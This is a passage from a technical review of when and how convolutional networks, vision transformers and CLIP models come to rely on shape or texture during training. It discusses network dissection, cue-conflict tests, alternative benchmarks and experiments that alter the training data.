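- similar colour: 18
- similar type of object: 13
- no clear pattern: 8

Units also change type in networks trained from scratch. *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes each unit by the ten images that activate it most, which avoids a fixed vocabulary. In an InceptionV3 network trained on ImageNet, one unit responded first to dark backgrounds, then to circles with a dark eye, and finally to heads with a dark eye. In a VGG16, a unit switched from orange circles to hands, which helped the network recognise bow ties because most bow-tie photographs show a person wearing one. Setting units back to their earlier responses reduced training accuracy most for the changes the method had ranked as most important, so the networks' answers depended on these changes.

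These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't estimate how common such changes are. It does measure the variety of concepts in a well-trained VGG16 by how spread out the units are on a map that places units with similar top images close together. The spread rose from 1.10 before training to 1.90 at epoch 5 and 2.09 at epoch 207, so about four fifths of the increase came in the first five epochs.

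### Thresholds, mixtures of units and scene photographs

The strict 0.5% threshold makes specific names more likely. When Zhou and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.25% to 4% on a fully trained network, looser thresholds gave more units the names of colours and textures. One unit that detected paintings and another that detected horses both matched "brown" best at a loose threshold. An early texture stage could therefore be visible at 4% and not at 0.5%, but they report no training curves at looser thresholds.

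The method is also worse at naming textures than objects. For units in the last convolutional layer that people had described as texture detectors, raters accepted the method's name 39% of the time, compared with 75% for object detectors.

A more basic limit is that the method looks for concepts only in single units. Bau and colleagues tested how much this matters by applying a random rotation to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205. The rotation replaces each unit with a weighted mixture of all 256, but it loses no information because the original values can be calculated exactly from the mixtures. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Zhou and colleagues then retrained the upper layers of a similar network and got 51.7% accuracy with rotated units and 51.9% with unrotated ones.

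The number of detectors may rise during training because the network is coming to encode more concepts, or because concepts it already encoded across many units are becoming aligned with single units. A read-out at the same checkpoints could distinguish these causes, because it can find a concept in any mixture of units.

How well concepts align with single units also depends on the architecture. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training, reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet while accuracy rose slightly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets the network rotate the axes of its representation more freely as it learns. ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation throughout, which is one reason not to assume that its detectors appear at the same points in training as AlexNet's.

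Scene photographs are another reason, because detecting objects helps a network classify scenes. A bed, for example, is good evidence for a bedroom. Zhou and colleagues found more unique detectors in networks trained on Places than in those trained on ImageNet. Networks trained without labels had many texture detectors and few object detectors. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published dissection curves for a classifier trained from scratch on ImageNet or Stylized ImageNet. The closest work is *GAN Dissection* (2018), which reports that units matching objects became more numerous and more accurate as a network learned to generate pictures of bedrooms.

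### Concept histories in Sparse CLIP

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) built a variant of CLIP whose units are easier to label. CLIP learns to match images with their captions. The group widened its final representation to 55,296 units and set negative values to zero. In the version they examined, fewer than 1% of the units are active for a typical input. Because captions and images share these units, researchers can infer a unit's meaning from the words and images that activate it most.

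They inspected this network at 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of training. At 1%, most units already responded to both images and words, and in the example units the two matched well. But some units changed their meaning completely later on:

- One responded at first to red fruits and assorted creatures, then to rose hips, and finally to the dog rose, the plant that bears them.
- Another went from goatees to the actor Ryan Gosling to the footballer David Beckham.
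- A third went from sports pictures in general to football and then to Lionel Messi.

When the second of these units switched from Gosling to Beckham, a different unit began representing Gosling. The network still represented the concept, so following one unit through training is not the same as following one concept. This also applies to the AlexNet histories.

The full run made about six passes through 2.2 billion image–caption pairs, so the 1% checkpoint came after roughly 132 million pairs. That is more images than a ResNet-50 processes in a complete 90-epoch run on ImageNet, which is about 115 million. The checkpoint may still be very early in terms of updates. Qin and colleagues used batches of about 32,000 pairs in their smaller experiments, and at that size 1% of the full run would be only about 4,000 updates. They did not sort the units into textures and shapes, so the units' histories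 show that features formed early and changed later, but not which kind came first.

### Order in depth and order in time

Much of the evidence cited for "textures first, objects later" concerns the layers of finished networks. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) examined four finished vision transformers and a ResNet-50. They labelled each unit with the best-fitting of 20,000 English words, using CLIP to compare the words with the images that most activated the unit. Colours dominated the first layers, textures were most common in the middle layers, and objects and living things dominated the last layers. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) describes a similar progression in a finished CLIP model, from colours and simple textures through objects to whole scenes.

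AlexNet has the same order. These are the units of the Places205 network that people could describe consistently, by type:

| Convolutional layer | Describable units | Colour | Texture | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 22 |
| 3 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 109 |
| 4 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 127 |
| 5 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 114 |

These results don't show when the units formed. Each update changes every layer, so texture units in layer 2 and object units in layer 5 could develop at the same time. Layer order is easy to confuse with training order. Dorszewski and colleagues, who had no training checkpoints, write that transformers "tend to learn basic concepts initially", but by "initially" they mean in the first layers.

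Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measured both orders in one network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs. They extracted 10,000 features from the layer before the classifier, each a direction in the representation rather than a single unit. For each feature $z$ they calculated two scores:

$$K(z) = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I(f_\ell \to z), \qquad \Lambda(z) = 1-\frac{1}{e}\sum_{i=1}^{e} I(f^{(i)} \to z)$$

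$I$ measures how well a linear read-out can predict the feature. $K$ is computed from $I$ at each layer $f_\ell$ of the finished network, and a high $K$ means that the feature is readable only in late layers. $\Lambda$ is computed from $I$ at the layer before the classifier at each epoch, $f^{(i)}$, and a high $\Lambda$ means that the feature became readable only late in training.

The correlation between the two was close to 0.5, so depth predicts time only loosely. Features with low $K$ included sky, grass and blurred backgrounds, while features with high $K$ included ears, whiskers and insect legs. This is the best evidence that simple surface features tend to become readable before structured parts. However, all 10,000 features come from the finished network, so the method can't find a feature that existed at epoch 5 and later disappeared.

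Features can also move between layers during training, which makes a feature's depth an even less reliable guide to when it was learned. Fel and colleagues found that the features with the most influence on the answers became readable in earlier layers as training went on. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) studied a small transformer trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a representation as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any image, and trained a separate one for each sampled epoch and layer. Features that moved by more than one layer mostly moved towards the input, and mostly early in training. The deeper layers also settled first, whereas one would expect them to settle last if training built the network from the bottom up.

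Järve and colleagues also counted class-specific features, meaning those that no second class activates even half as strongly as the first.

| Epoch | Active features | Class-specific | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 70 | 8% |
| 100 | 959 | 259 | 27% |
| 200 | 1,308 | 401 | 31% |
| 300 | 1,406 | 461 | 33% |

About three quarters of the rise in the share came in the first third of training. A class-specific feature may still depend on texture, since one that responded only to a leopard's spots would count as class-specific. The study covers one training objective and doesn't test whether the pattern repeats with other starting weights.

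Simple features do not all develop in the same way either. *IRIS* (2026) tracked units in a large CLIP transformer that respond to lines of a particular orientation. This selectivity matured very early in the shallow layers, while the deep layers gradually lost it.

In *FastCAV* (2025), Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and found that textures became easier to detect over training. After every epoch, they tested whether a single direction in the representation could separate pictures of one Broden texture from random pictures. They found this direction by subtracting the mean representation of all the pictures from the mean for the texture. Accuracy was higher in the early and middle stages of the network than in the last, and it jumped when the learning rate dropped, as most training curves do. Some textures became harder to detect in deeper stages. "Wave"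 was the easiest to detect in stage 2 but ranked 32nd in stage 5, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout.

Schmalwasser and colleagues did not track shapes for comparison, and a direction may partly separate close-ups of surfaces from photographs of objects in general. Even so, the result complements the falling texture count in Islam and colleagues' ResNet-50, since individual textures can become easier to recover while a smaller share of the units depends on texture.

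## What networks choose at each point in training when shape and texture conflict

A network can encode an object's shape and still classify the object by texture, so researchers need separate tests to learn which cue it uses at each point in training. Few have run such tests, and most used the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues or a test borrowed from child psychology.

### Texture answers peak early, then fall

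Hermann and colleagues tested Inception-ResNet v2, a large convolutional network, on cue-conflict images throughout its ImageNet training. They trained one copy on centre crops and another on random crops, the usual practice, in which a crop may cover as little as 8% of the photograph. In both copies, texture match peaked very early and then fell. The centre-crop copy had the higher shape match at every stage.

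Shape bias can therefore rise just because texture match falls, as in these invented numbers:

| Checkpoint | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 15% | 65% | 20% | 19% |
| Middle | 15% | 45% | 40% | 25% |
| Late | 13% | 35% | 52% | 27% |

Shape bias rises at each step, although the network never gives more shape answers and ends up giving fewer. At its most accurate checkpoint, the random-crop copy had a shape match of 15.1% and a texture match of 50.2%, so about 35% of its answers matched neither cue. Texture match may fall because the network becomes specialised in photographs, so it gets worse at recognising anything in repainted images and its answers scatter. In that case, we could infer little about shape from the fall.

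Hernández-Cámara and colleagues followed a CLIP transformer from random weights to epoch 65 and tested it without discarding any answers. For each cue-conflict image they compared two captions, one naming the shape class and one naming the texture class, and counted whichever caption the model placed closer to the image. Every texture answer that the model stops giving therefore becomes a shape answer, even if the model recognises neither cue. Suppose a model never recognises the shape, recognises the texture in 60% of the images, and picks at random on the rest. It will choose texture 80% of the time. If it later recognises the texture in only 40%, it will choose texture 70% of the time, and the curve will have moved towards shape although the model still recognises no shapes.

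Their texture curve fell as accuracy on ordinary small photographs rose (correlation −0.74), and the model's sensitivity to noise fell with the texture curve (correlation 0.62). They suggest a shared mechanism, which is possible, but any two curves that mostly move in one direction over training will correlate even without one.

Ordinary ResNet-50s don't clearly show a move towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reports on three training runs from different starting weights, which showed the lasting texture preference mentioned earlier, with an average shape bias of about 0.43. Elsewhere the paper reports 0.32 and 0.34 for fully trained ordinary ResNet-50s, depending on the training photographs. If 0.43 is an average over the whole run, shape bias may have fallen during training, but the figures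 may also differ because they average over different things.

They also trained networks on images that started out blurred, pale and low in contrast and gradually became clear, imitating the development of human sight. These networks strongly favoured shape by about epoch 10 and continued to do so. ResNet-50 therefore does not have to go through a long texture phase, whatever causes the early texture answers in other networks.

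### Fifteen networks choose between shape and colour

Psychologists test children's preference for shape by showing them an unfamiliar object, giving it a made-up name such as "dax", and asking which of several other objects is also a dax. From about the age of two, children tend to choose the one with the same shape. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapted this test for Inception, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Each trial uses three photographs, one of the object to be matched and two of the possible matches. In one trial, the object is a silver tuning fork, and the possible matches are a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo. The network's choice is the match whose representation just before the final layer is more similar to the object's.

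The 15 trained copies of the network differed only in their random starting weights. The table gives the average share of shape choices, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test photographs | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| From a psychology laboratory, 50 trials | 44.8% (8.4) | 62.8% (4.9) |
| From the web, 30 trials | 59.3% (7.3) | 95.8% (3.7) |

The preference for shape emerged very early, long before the networks finished learning to classify. It also fluctuated by up to three standard deviations within each network during training. Among the finished networks, it was barely correlated with accuracy (0.15 and −0.06), but their accuracies were so similar that a relation would have been hard to detect.

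Ritter and colleagues describe the variation between copies as large and conclude that some networks prefer shape more strongly than others. The tests are too short to establish that. If every finished network chose shape with the same probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials, the standard deviation across networks would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is 6.8 percentage points for the laboratory photographs and 3.7 for the web photographs. The observed values are 4.9 and 3.7. So the copies may differ only in which trials they happen to answer by shape. This comparison is rough, because some trials are easier than others and the 50 laboratory trials use only ten sets of objects, each on five backgrounds. The same noise affects the fluctuations within a run. The average rise is much more secure, since it appears across 15 networks and on both sets of photographs.

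The test sets shape against colour, not texture, and a network could prefer shape to colour but still prefer texture to shape. With the web photographs, the networks also favour shape from the start, when they have learned little, so some of the final preference may not come from training.

### How few examples can produce a shape preference

ImageNet has about 1,300 photographs per class, far more than a child needs to learn a word. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) asked how little data a network needs to develop a preference for shape. They trained small networks on artificial objects whose names depended only on shape, while colour and texture varied at random. Then they showed each network an object and three possible matches, one with the same shape, one with the same colour and one with the same texture. All the shapes, colours and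 textures were new to the network. A network guessing at random would pick the shape match a third of the time, and they counted 70% as a substantial preference.

Their simplest network received no pictures, only 60 binary digits, with 20 each for shape, colour and texture. The other was a small convolutional network that received images of coloured polygons. These are the training sets with which each network reached 70%, averaged over ten runs:

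| Network | Categories | Examples of each | Total examples | Shape choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits | 2 | 6 | 12 | 71% |
| Binary digits | 4 | 3 | 12 | 80% |
| Images | 4 | 12 | 48 | 70% |
| Images | 8 | 6 | 48 | 75% |
| Images | 32 | 3 | 96 | 74% |

The network trained on only 48 images, but it went through them up to 400 times. With about five batches per pass, that is up to about 2,000 updates. On ImageNet, with the usual batches of 256, 2,000 updates would cover less than half an epoch.

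The comparison shouldn't be taken further, because only shape predicts these labels, as in an extreme version of Stylized ImageNet. When Feinman and Lake named the objects by colour, the convolutional network developed a colour preference from only six images, three in each of two categories. One pixel is enough to identify a colour, but identifying a shape takes many. Small networks can learn to prefer shape quickly, but they learn to prefer colour from even less data. The numbers in the table don't predict when a preference for shape will appear in training on photographs, where several cues predict the label.

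In a further experiment, they trained 20 networks to name shapes, colours and textures at once, with most of the names referring to shapes. During the first 30 epochs, networks whose shape choices increased more also learned more shape names, with a correlation of 0.76. Toddlers show a similar relation between shape choices and vocabulary. In the networks, the correlation may arise simply because those that learn to tell shapes apart faster do better on both measures.

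Feinman and Lake stored the texture in a fourth image channel, separate from red, green and blue. When they instead painted the texture onto the object in the ordinary way, the untrained network already preferred shape. How texture is added to the image therefore matters for every study that starts from random weights.

### Removing the texture from the background

In the original cue-conflict images, the texture covers the background as well as the object, so a cat with elephant skin stands in front of more elephant skin. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, gradually faded the background to white, leaving the texture only on the object. They compared images in threes, as in the tests for children. They counted a network as choosing shape if its representation of the first image was closer to that of an image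 with the same shape than to that of an image with the same texture.

With the full background, a fully trained ImageNet ResNet-50 chose shape 2% of the time. With a white background, it chose shape slightly more often than texture. A supervised transformer, a CLIP transformer and a network trained on video from a child's head camera rose to between 70% and 80%, and a ResNet-50 trained without labels came close to 100%. The supervised networks showed a very similar pattern on the original classification test, which doesn't use the threes, so the change is due to the background and not to the new procedure.

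The change can happen without any change in the network. Recall that ResNet-50 averages each unit over 49 positions before its final layer. Suppose that an object covers 15 of them, that a texture unit has the value 1 wherever the texture appears, and that a shape unit has the value 2 at ten positions along the outline:

| Background | Texture unit, averaged | Shape unit, averaged |
|---|---|---|
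| Textured | 49/49 = 1.00 | 20/49 = 0.41 |
| White | 15/49 = 0.31 | 20/49 = 0.41 |

If the final layer gives both units the same weight, the network classifies by texture in the first case and by shape in the second. The texture bias on the original images and the shape preference on the altered ones can both be real properties of the same network.

Which version is fairer is debatable. In most photographs an animal's coat doesn't extend across the background, which is a reason to prefer the white version, but a white background also makes the outline unusually sharp. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks still followed texture when one object's silhouette was filled with another object's surface. Tartaglini and colleagues point out that such fillings can erase the first object's inner contours and bring in recognisable parts of the second.

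An untrained ResNet-50 already preferred shape on the altered cue-conflict images, strongly so on a white background, and chose it more often than the trained ResNet-50 did. Two images with the same shape in the same place share many pixels, and even random filters respond to that overlap. When Tartaglini and colleagues placed the objects at random positions, all networks still chose shape more often than chance, so overlapping pixels don't fully explain the preference.

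Their last experiment, with 16 simple new shapes and 16 new textures, provides the better evidence that training helps. When the positions varied, the untrained ResNet-50 was near chance, while the trained ResNet-50 and the supervised and CLIP transformers chose shape more often than their untrained versions. The preference still shrank as the objects got larger and showed more texture, and some networks switched to texture at the largest sizes.

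*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) repeated the background test on 86 trained networks. Removing the background texture consistently and substantially raised their shape-bias scores, which were adjusted for how well each network recognised shapes. Training on stylised images raised scores on the original test about as much as removing the background did for ordinary networks. A higher score can therefore mean that a network has become better at ignoring texture without recognising shape any better.

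### What people and networks see in the images

Kim and colleagues think the problems go beyond the background. They argue that because style transfer relies on an ImageNet network's features, its results often don't match what people would call shape and texture. They compared the accuracy of many networks, class by class, on cue-conflict images and on plain silhouettes and edge drawings. Shape accuracy on cue-conflict images correlated with accuracy on the edge drawings but not on the silhouettes. Texture accuracy also correlated with accuracy on these shape images, which suggests that the texture cue contains some shape.

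If shape match mainly reflects edges and inner contours, it may not rise when a read-out can first recover an object's silhouette. This affects how shape match compares with the other measures in the checkpoint studies.

People also find the textures hard to recognise, though estimates vary widely. The lowest estimate of their accuracy is 14.2%, which Hermann and colleagues calculated from the original experiment, where chance is 6.25%. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, people named the texture correctly 42% of the time and the shape 78%. These participants had first seen three sample pictures of each class, and they named both cues in every image. In the original experiment, people saw each image only briefly and gave a single answer, so some may have reverted to naming the shape. The 14.2% therefore probably understates how recognisable the textures are. Even in the easier survey, people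 agreed with each other much less about textures than about shapes.

That weakens the comparison between people and networks, because people may choose shape partly because they can't identify the texture. Participants in the original experiment also answered by clicking on small category silhouettes, which Burgert and colleagues think could have pushed unsure participants towards shape. Neither problem explains why networks chose texture.

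Another objection concerns the list of possible answers. The standard scoring considers only those ImageNet classes that belong to the test's 16 categories. If a network's top answer is "rabbit" and rabbits aren't in the list, the scoring moves on to its best answer among the remaining classes. Kim and colleagues measured how much difference this makes for a range of convolutional networks:

| Scoring | Shape answers | Texture answers | Implied shape bias |
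|---|---|---|---|
| Within the 16 categories | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Among all 1,000 classes | 4% | 21% | 16% |

The last column follows from the two averages. The restricted list distorts the results towards shape. With the full list, these networks look even more biased towards texture, and they match neither cue on three quarters of the images.

### A replacement that separates the cues

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 source images from 20 categories. Ten categories, such as hourglass and clock, are easy to recognise by shape, and ten, such as strawberry and brain coral, by texture. The shape images show an object's contours as white lines on black, and the texture images show rearranged patches from inside an object. In a survey, people named the shapes correctly 99% of the time and the textures 87%.

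The score uses the network's full ranking of the 1,000 classes. If the correct class for image $i$ has rank $r_i$, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i},$$

calculated separately for the shape images and the texture images. A correct class in second place earns half a point and one in hundredth place a hundredth. For example, ranks of 1, 2 and 10 on three images give a sensitivity of 0.53. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. On this measure a standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on cue-conflict images.

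Reporting the two sensitivities separately makes it easier to follow a network through training, because a fall in one cannot be mistaken for a rise in the other. The 0.49 is harder to interpret. The shape and texture images show different categories, so choosing easier textures or harder shapes would change every network's measured preference. Each image also contains only one cue, so the benchmark measures how well a network recognises each cue alone, and this doesn't determine which cue it follows when the two conflict.

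As a check, Kim and colleagues scored 32 ResNet-50s trained in various ways. In three networks whose training deliberately emphasised shape, their benchmark showed a significant shift towards shape, but the older cue-conflict test didn't. In networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to images, only the cue-conflict test showed such a shift. Kim and colleagues count this as an error of the cue-conflict test, because such training isn't meant to teach shape. But it might do so anyway, in which case the cue-conflict test was right. The result for the shape-trained networks isn't decisive either, because there were only three of them.

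### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues dispute the texture bias more directly. Like Jiang and colleagues, they distinguish the cue a network follows when cues conflict from the cues it depends on in ordinary photographs. So they weakened one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, then used a 6 × 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, to disrupt local shape as well. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

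| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

This is their evidence that ImageNet networks rely mainly on local shape. The results show that a basic ResNet-50 can classify many photographs with much of their fine texture gone, but the ranking of the cues is less certain. The manipulations differ in strength, and a cue will seem less important if less of it is removed. In the group's own measurements at nearly the same settings, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape.

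Shuffling also adds straight edges between the pieces. To check their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the same grid lines on photographs without moving anything. For the basic ResNet-50, the lines alone reduced relative accuracy to 81% with a 4 × 4 grid, compared with 55% for full shuffling. With an 8 × 8 grid the figures were 54% and 7%. The lines therefore cost two fifths to half as much accuracy as the complete manipulation. The group rightly says that they don't explain the whole effect, but they explain a good deal of it. (The lines also interrupt contours slightly, so not all of their cost is an artefact.)

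The results also depend on the choice of photographs. The 800 test photographs came from 16 broad categories, and a ResNet-50 classified most of them with great confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept only 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Local shape still mattered more in 88% of classes, but the loss from smoothing was almost twice as large as on the selected photographs.

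Kim and colleagues reply that the method doesn't fully account for low-level texture, and that it didn't show the expected shift towards shape in their shape-trained networks. They similarly object that the test of Tartaglini and colleagues neglects local shape. But they agree with Burgert and colleagues that the standard ResNet-50 doesn't depend strongly on texture.

The two ResNet-50s in the table come closest to a comparison over time, since the basic one trained for 100 epochs and the modern one for 600. But the modern recipe also blended photographs, pasted pieces of one into another and erased random patches. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that training on such images could make a network more tolerant of shuffling, so the modern network's higher score isn't evidence that longer training strengthens a network's use of shape.

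### Which findings about timing hold up

The cue-conflict images have the same flaws at every checkpoint, so those flaws can distort the level of a curve but can't easily produce an early peak in texture match followed by a long fall. That pattern therefore holds for Inception-ResNet v2 on these images. The higher shape match of the centre-crop copy also holds, because both copies were given the same test.

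Claims about which cue a network favours are much less certain. An ordinary ResNet-50 may favour texture at every epoch when texture fills the image, but favour shape for part or all of its training when the background is white. On a white background, the untrained network strongly favours shape, so its preference for shape might even fall before it rises. The dispute over cue-conflict images does not affect the early preference that Ritter and colleagues found, but that preference was between shape and colour rather than shape and texture.

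As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published curves across training checkpoints for an ImageNet classifier using white backgrounds, suppressed cues or REFINED-BIAS. The most useful of these would be curves for white-background images, with shape and texture matches scored separately and an untrained network as the baseline, because these images keep the two cues in conflict without letting texture fill the whole picture.

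## Experiments that change the training data

In ordinary photographs, shape and texture nearly always indicate the same label, so a network's training history can't show whether it could have learned shape sooner. Several groups have therefore changed the training images, their labels or their order.

### The same images with two sets of labels

Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. They trained one copy of each network to classify the shape and another to classify the texture. If convolutional networks were inherently bad at shape, the copies trained on shape should have learned more slowly or ended up less accurate than those trained on texture.

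They used three sets of images. One was the cue-conflict set of Geirhos and colleagues. Another consisted of photographs with 19 kinds of damage, such as fog or motion blur, where the object's class counted as the shape and the kind of damage as the texture. For both sets, nobody knows how accurately a perfect observer could name each cue, so a difference between the shape and texture tasks could come from the images. The cue-conflict set is also unbalanced, because the networks trained on nine source pictures per class for shape but only two for texture.

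The third set avoids these problems. It uses figures that the psychologist David Navon introduced in the 1970s, in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter, such as an H made of S's. The large letter is the shape and the small one is the texture. Naming the shape and naming the texture have the same 26 possible answers, the cues differ only in size, and a perfect score is possible on both tasks. Hermann and colleagues drew every pair of different letters at five positions, which gives 26 × 25 × 5 = 3,250 images, and tilted each by up to 45 degrees. When the task was to name the large letter, the test images used three small letters that were absent from the training images, and vice versa.

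Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer images and fewer epochs to do so. Training took about 4,000 updates in total, fewer than one epoch on ImageNet takes. BagNet-17, which sees patches of 17 pixels, instead learned texture more easily than shape on both the Navon letters and the cue-conflict images. This suggests that local fragments are not enough to name the large letter.

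Hermann and colleagues conclude that texture bias comes from training on ImageNet and not from the architecture. The experiment shows that these networks can easily learn shape. But in each task only shape or only texture predicted the label, whereas on ImageNet both do, and a network that easily learns either one might still prefer texture when it can use both. The small letters also have shapes of their own, so the test compares large patterns with small repeated ones. An animal's fur might be easier to learn than either.

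*Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020) used labels to control whether networks became biased towards shape or texture. It combined randomly chosen pairs of training images by style transfer and trained three networks on the results. One network's labels came from the image that supplied the shape, another's from the image that supplied the texture, and the third's from both. The first network became biased towards shape and the second towards texture, although they had trained on the same images.

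### Crops

Standard ImageNet training shows the network a random crop of each photograph, covering 54% of it on average. Hermann and colleagues suspected that this favours texture, since a small crop of a cat can contain plenty of fur but little of the outline. They trained each of four networks once with random crops and once with centre crops.

| Network | Shape bias, random → centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random → centre crops |
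|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% → 37.5% | 56.4% → 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% → 15.8% | 71.8% → 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% → 28.4% | 76.6% → 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% → 27.9% | 80.3% → 77.3% |

Shape bias rose in all four networks, at least partly because they gave more shape answers. In ResNet-50, shape match rose from 11.7% to 16.3%. That alone would have raised shape bias to 25.2%, about two thirds of the total increase. In Inception-ResNet v2, texture match also rose slightly, so the entire increase in shape bias came from additional shape answers.

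The size of the effect is less certain. Another ResNet-50 trained with centre crops, but without randomly mirroring the photographs, had a shape bias of 25.2% instead of 28.4%. The direction is well supported, though, because raising the minimum size of the random crops in steps from 8% to 64% also increased ResNet-50's shape bias.

### Colour, blur and noise

Hermann and colleagues then altered the appearance of half the training images, still using random crops. Random noise had the largest effect of any single change and raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7%. Distorting the colours raised it to 25.8% and blurring to 25.2%. Rotating images by quarter turns made no difference. When they combined the changes, the effects added up:

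| Training, each row adding to the one above | Shape match | Texture match | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 90 epochs | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes to 75% of images instead of 50% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
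| 270 epochs instead of 90 | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The blur row may contain a copying error. Its shape match, texture match and shape bias are identical to the paper's values for noise alone, although the two networks differ in accuracy. This doesn't affect the overall trend.

Shape match more than tripled from the first row to the last, while the share of images that got neither label stayed close to 40%. So the networks gave shape answers where they had previously given texture answers. The last two steps are harder to interpret. They raised shape bias from 48.7% to 62.2%, but accuracy stayed between 30% and 31% on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes and near 15% on Stylized ImageNet. Those scores would probably have risen too if these steps had made the network generally better at recognising shapes.

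### Longer training and higher learning rates

The last row combines longer training with heavily altered images, so it does not show that an ordinary ResNet-50 would become shape-biased if it trained for long enough.

Another of Hermann and colleagues' networks also suggests that longer training increases shape bias when the images vary more. A ResNet-50 trained for 1,000 epochs with random crops, colour distortion and blur reached a shape bias of 40.4%, compared with 30.7% for the network trained for 90 epochs with the same three kinds of change. However, the two recipes differed in other ways, including batch size. The 1,000-epoch network was a comparison for SimCLR, a method that trains a network without labels to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. SimCLR reached 37.0%, so the altered images, rather than the absence of labels, seem to explain why its shape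 bias is higher than that of ordinary training.

Hermann and colleagues tested learning rates on a smaller task with 16 broad classes and 1,000 images of each. They trained ResNet-50 for 40,000 updates, about 640 passes through the data, and averaged three runs at each setting. Networks trained at higher learning rates gave more shape answers, and those trained at the lowest rate gave the most texture answers. They suggest that large steps make training noisier, which might act like adding noise to the images, but they didn't test this. They compared whole runs at different rates, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network gives more texture answers when its learning rate drops partway through training.

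### The cost in accuracy

The network with the highest shape bias in the table lost 5.5 percentage points of ImageNet accuracy. Hermann and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they plotted their networks alongside those Geirhos and colleagues trained on stylised images.

Some ways of raising shape bias reduce accuracy, but there is no general rule that a network must give up accuracy to use shape. Colour distortion and blur together did not reduce accuracy, and the 1,000-epoch network was slightly more accurate than its ordinary counterpart (76.3% against 75.8%), with nearly twice the shape bias. Most of the loss came with the larger crops and the stronger changes. Larger crops give the network less variety, which probably reduces accuracy whatever happens to shape bias. Among 16 networks trained with one standard recipe, the more accurate ones had higher shape bias.

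### Shape bias after a return to photographs

A network that first learns to use shape might keep using it when later trained on natural images. In the clearest test, Islam and colleagues (2022) trained networks on stylised and natural images together, then on natural images alone, following a method introduced by Geirhos and colleagues. They repeated this with their own extra loss term, which rewards similar representations of two stylised versions of an image.

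| Training | ResNet-50 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 21.8% | 25.6% | 24.1% |
| Both together | 39.3% | 43.8% | 39.2% |
| Both together, then natural only | 22.9% | 25.1% | 26.2% |
| Both together, with the extra term | 51.9% | 46.6% | 56.3% |
| The same, then natural only | 26.1% | 26.7% | 27.1% |

Fine-tuning removed about 94% of ResNet-50's gain in shape bias, and ResNet-34 ended with a slightly lower shape bias than ordinary training produces. With the extra term, the networks kept slightly more of their gain, but none kept more than about a seventh. The shape count also fell, so the change was not confined to the final layer.

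Islam and colleagues made their own cue-conflict images for this test, using AdaIN at half strength. This leaves some of the original surface in the picture, which gives some extra support to the shape class. That could raise every figure in the table, but it can't explain why shape bias disappears during fine-tuning.

The networks saw natural images from the start, so the experiment does not quite test the effect of learning shape *first*. A stricter version would train on stylised images alone and then switch to photographs. Still, these networks return to using texture once it predicts the label again, which counts against the idea that an early preference for shape sustains itself.

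### Blur first, sharp images later

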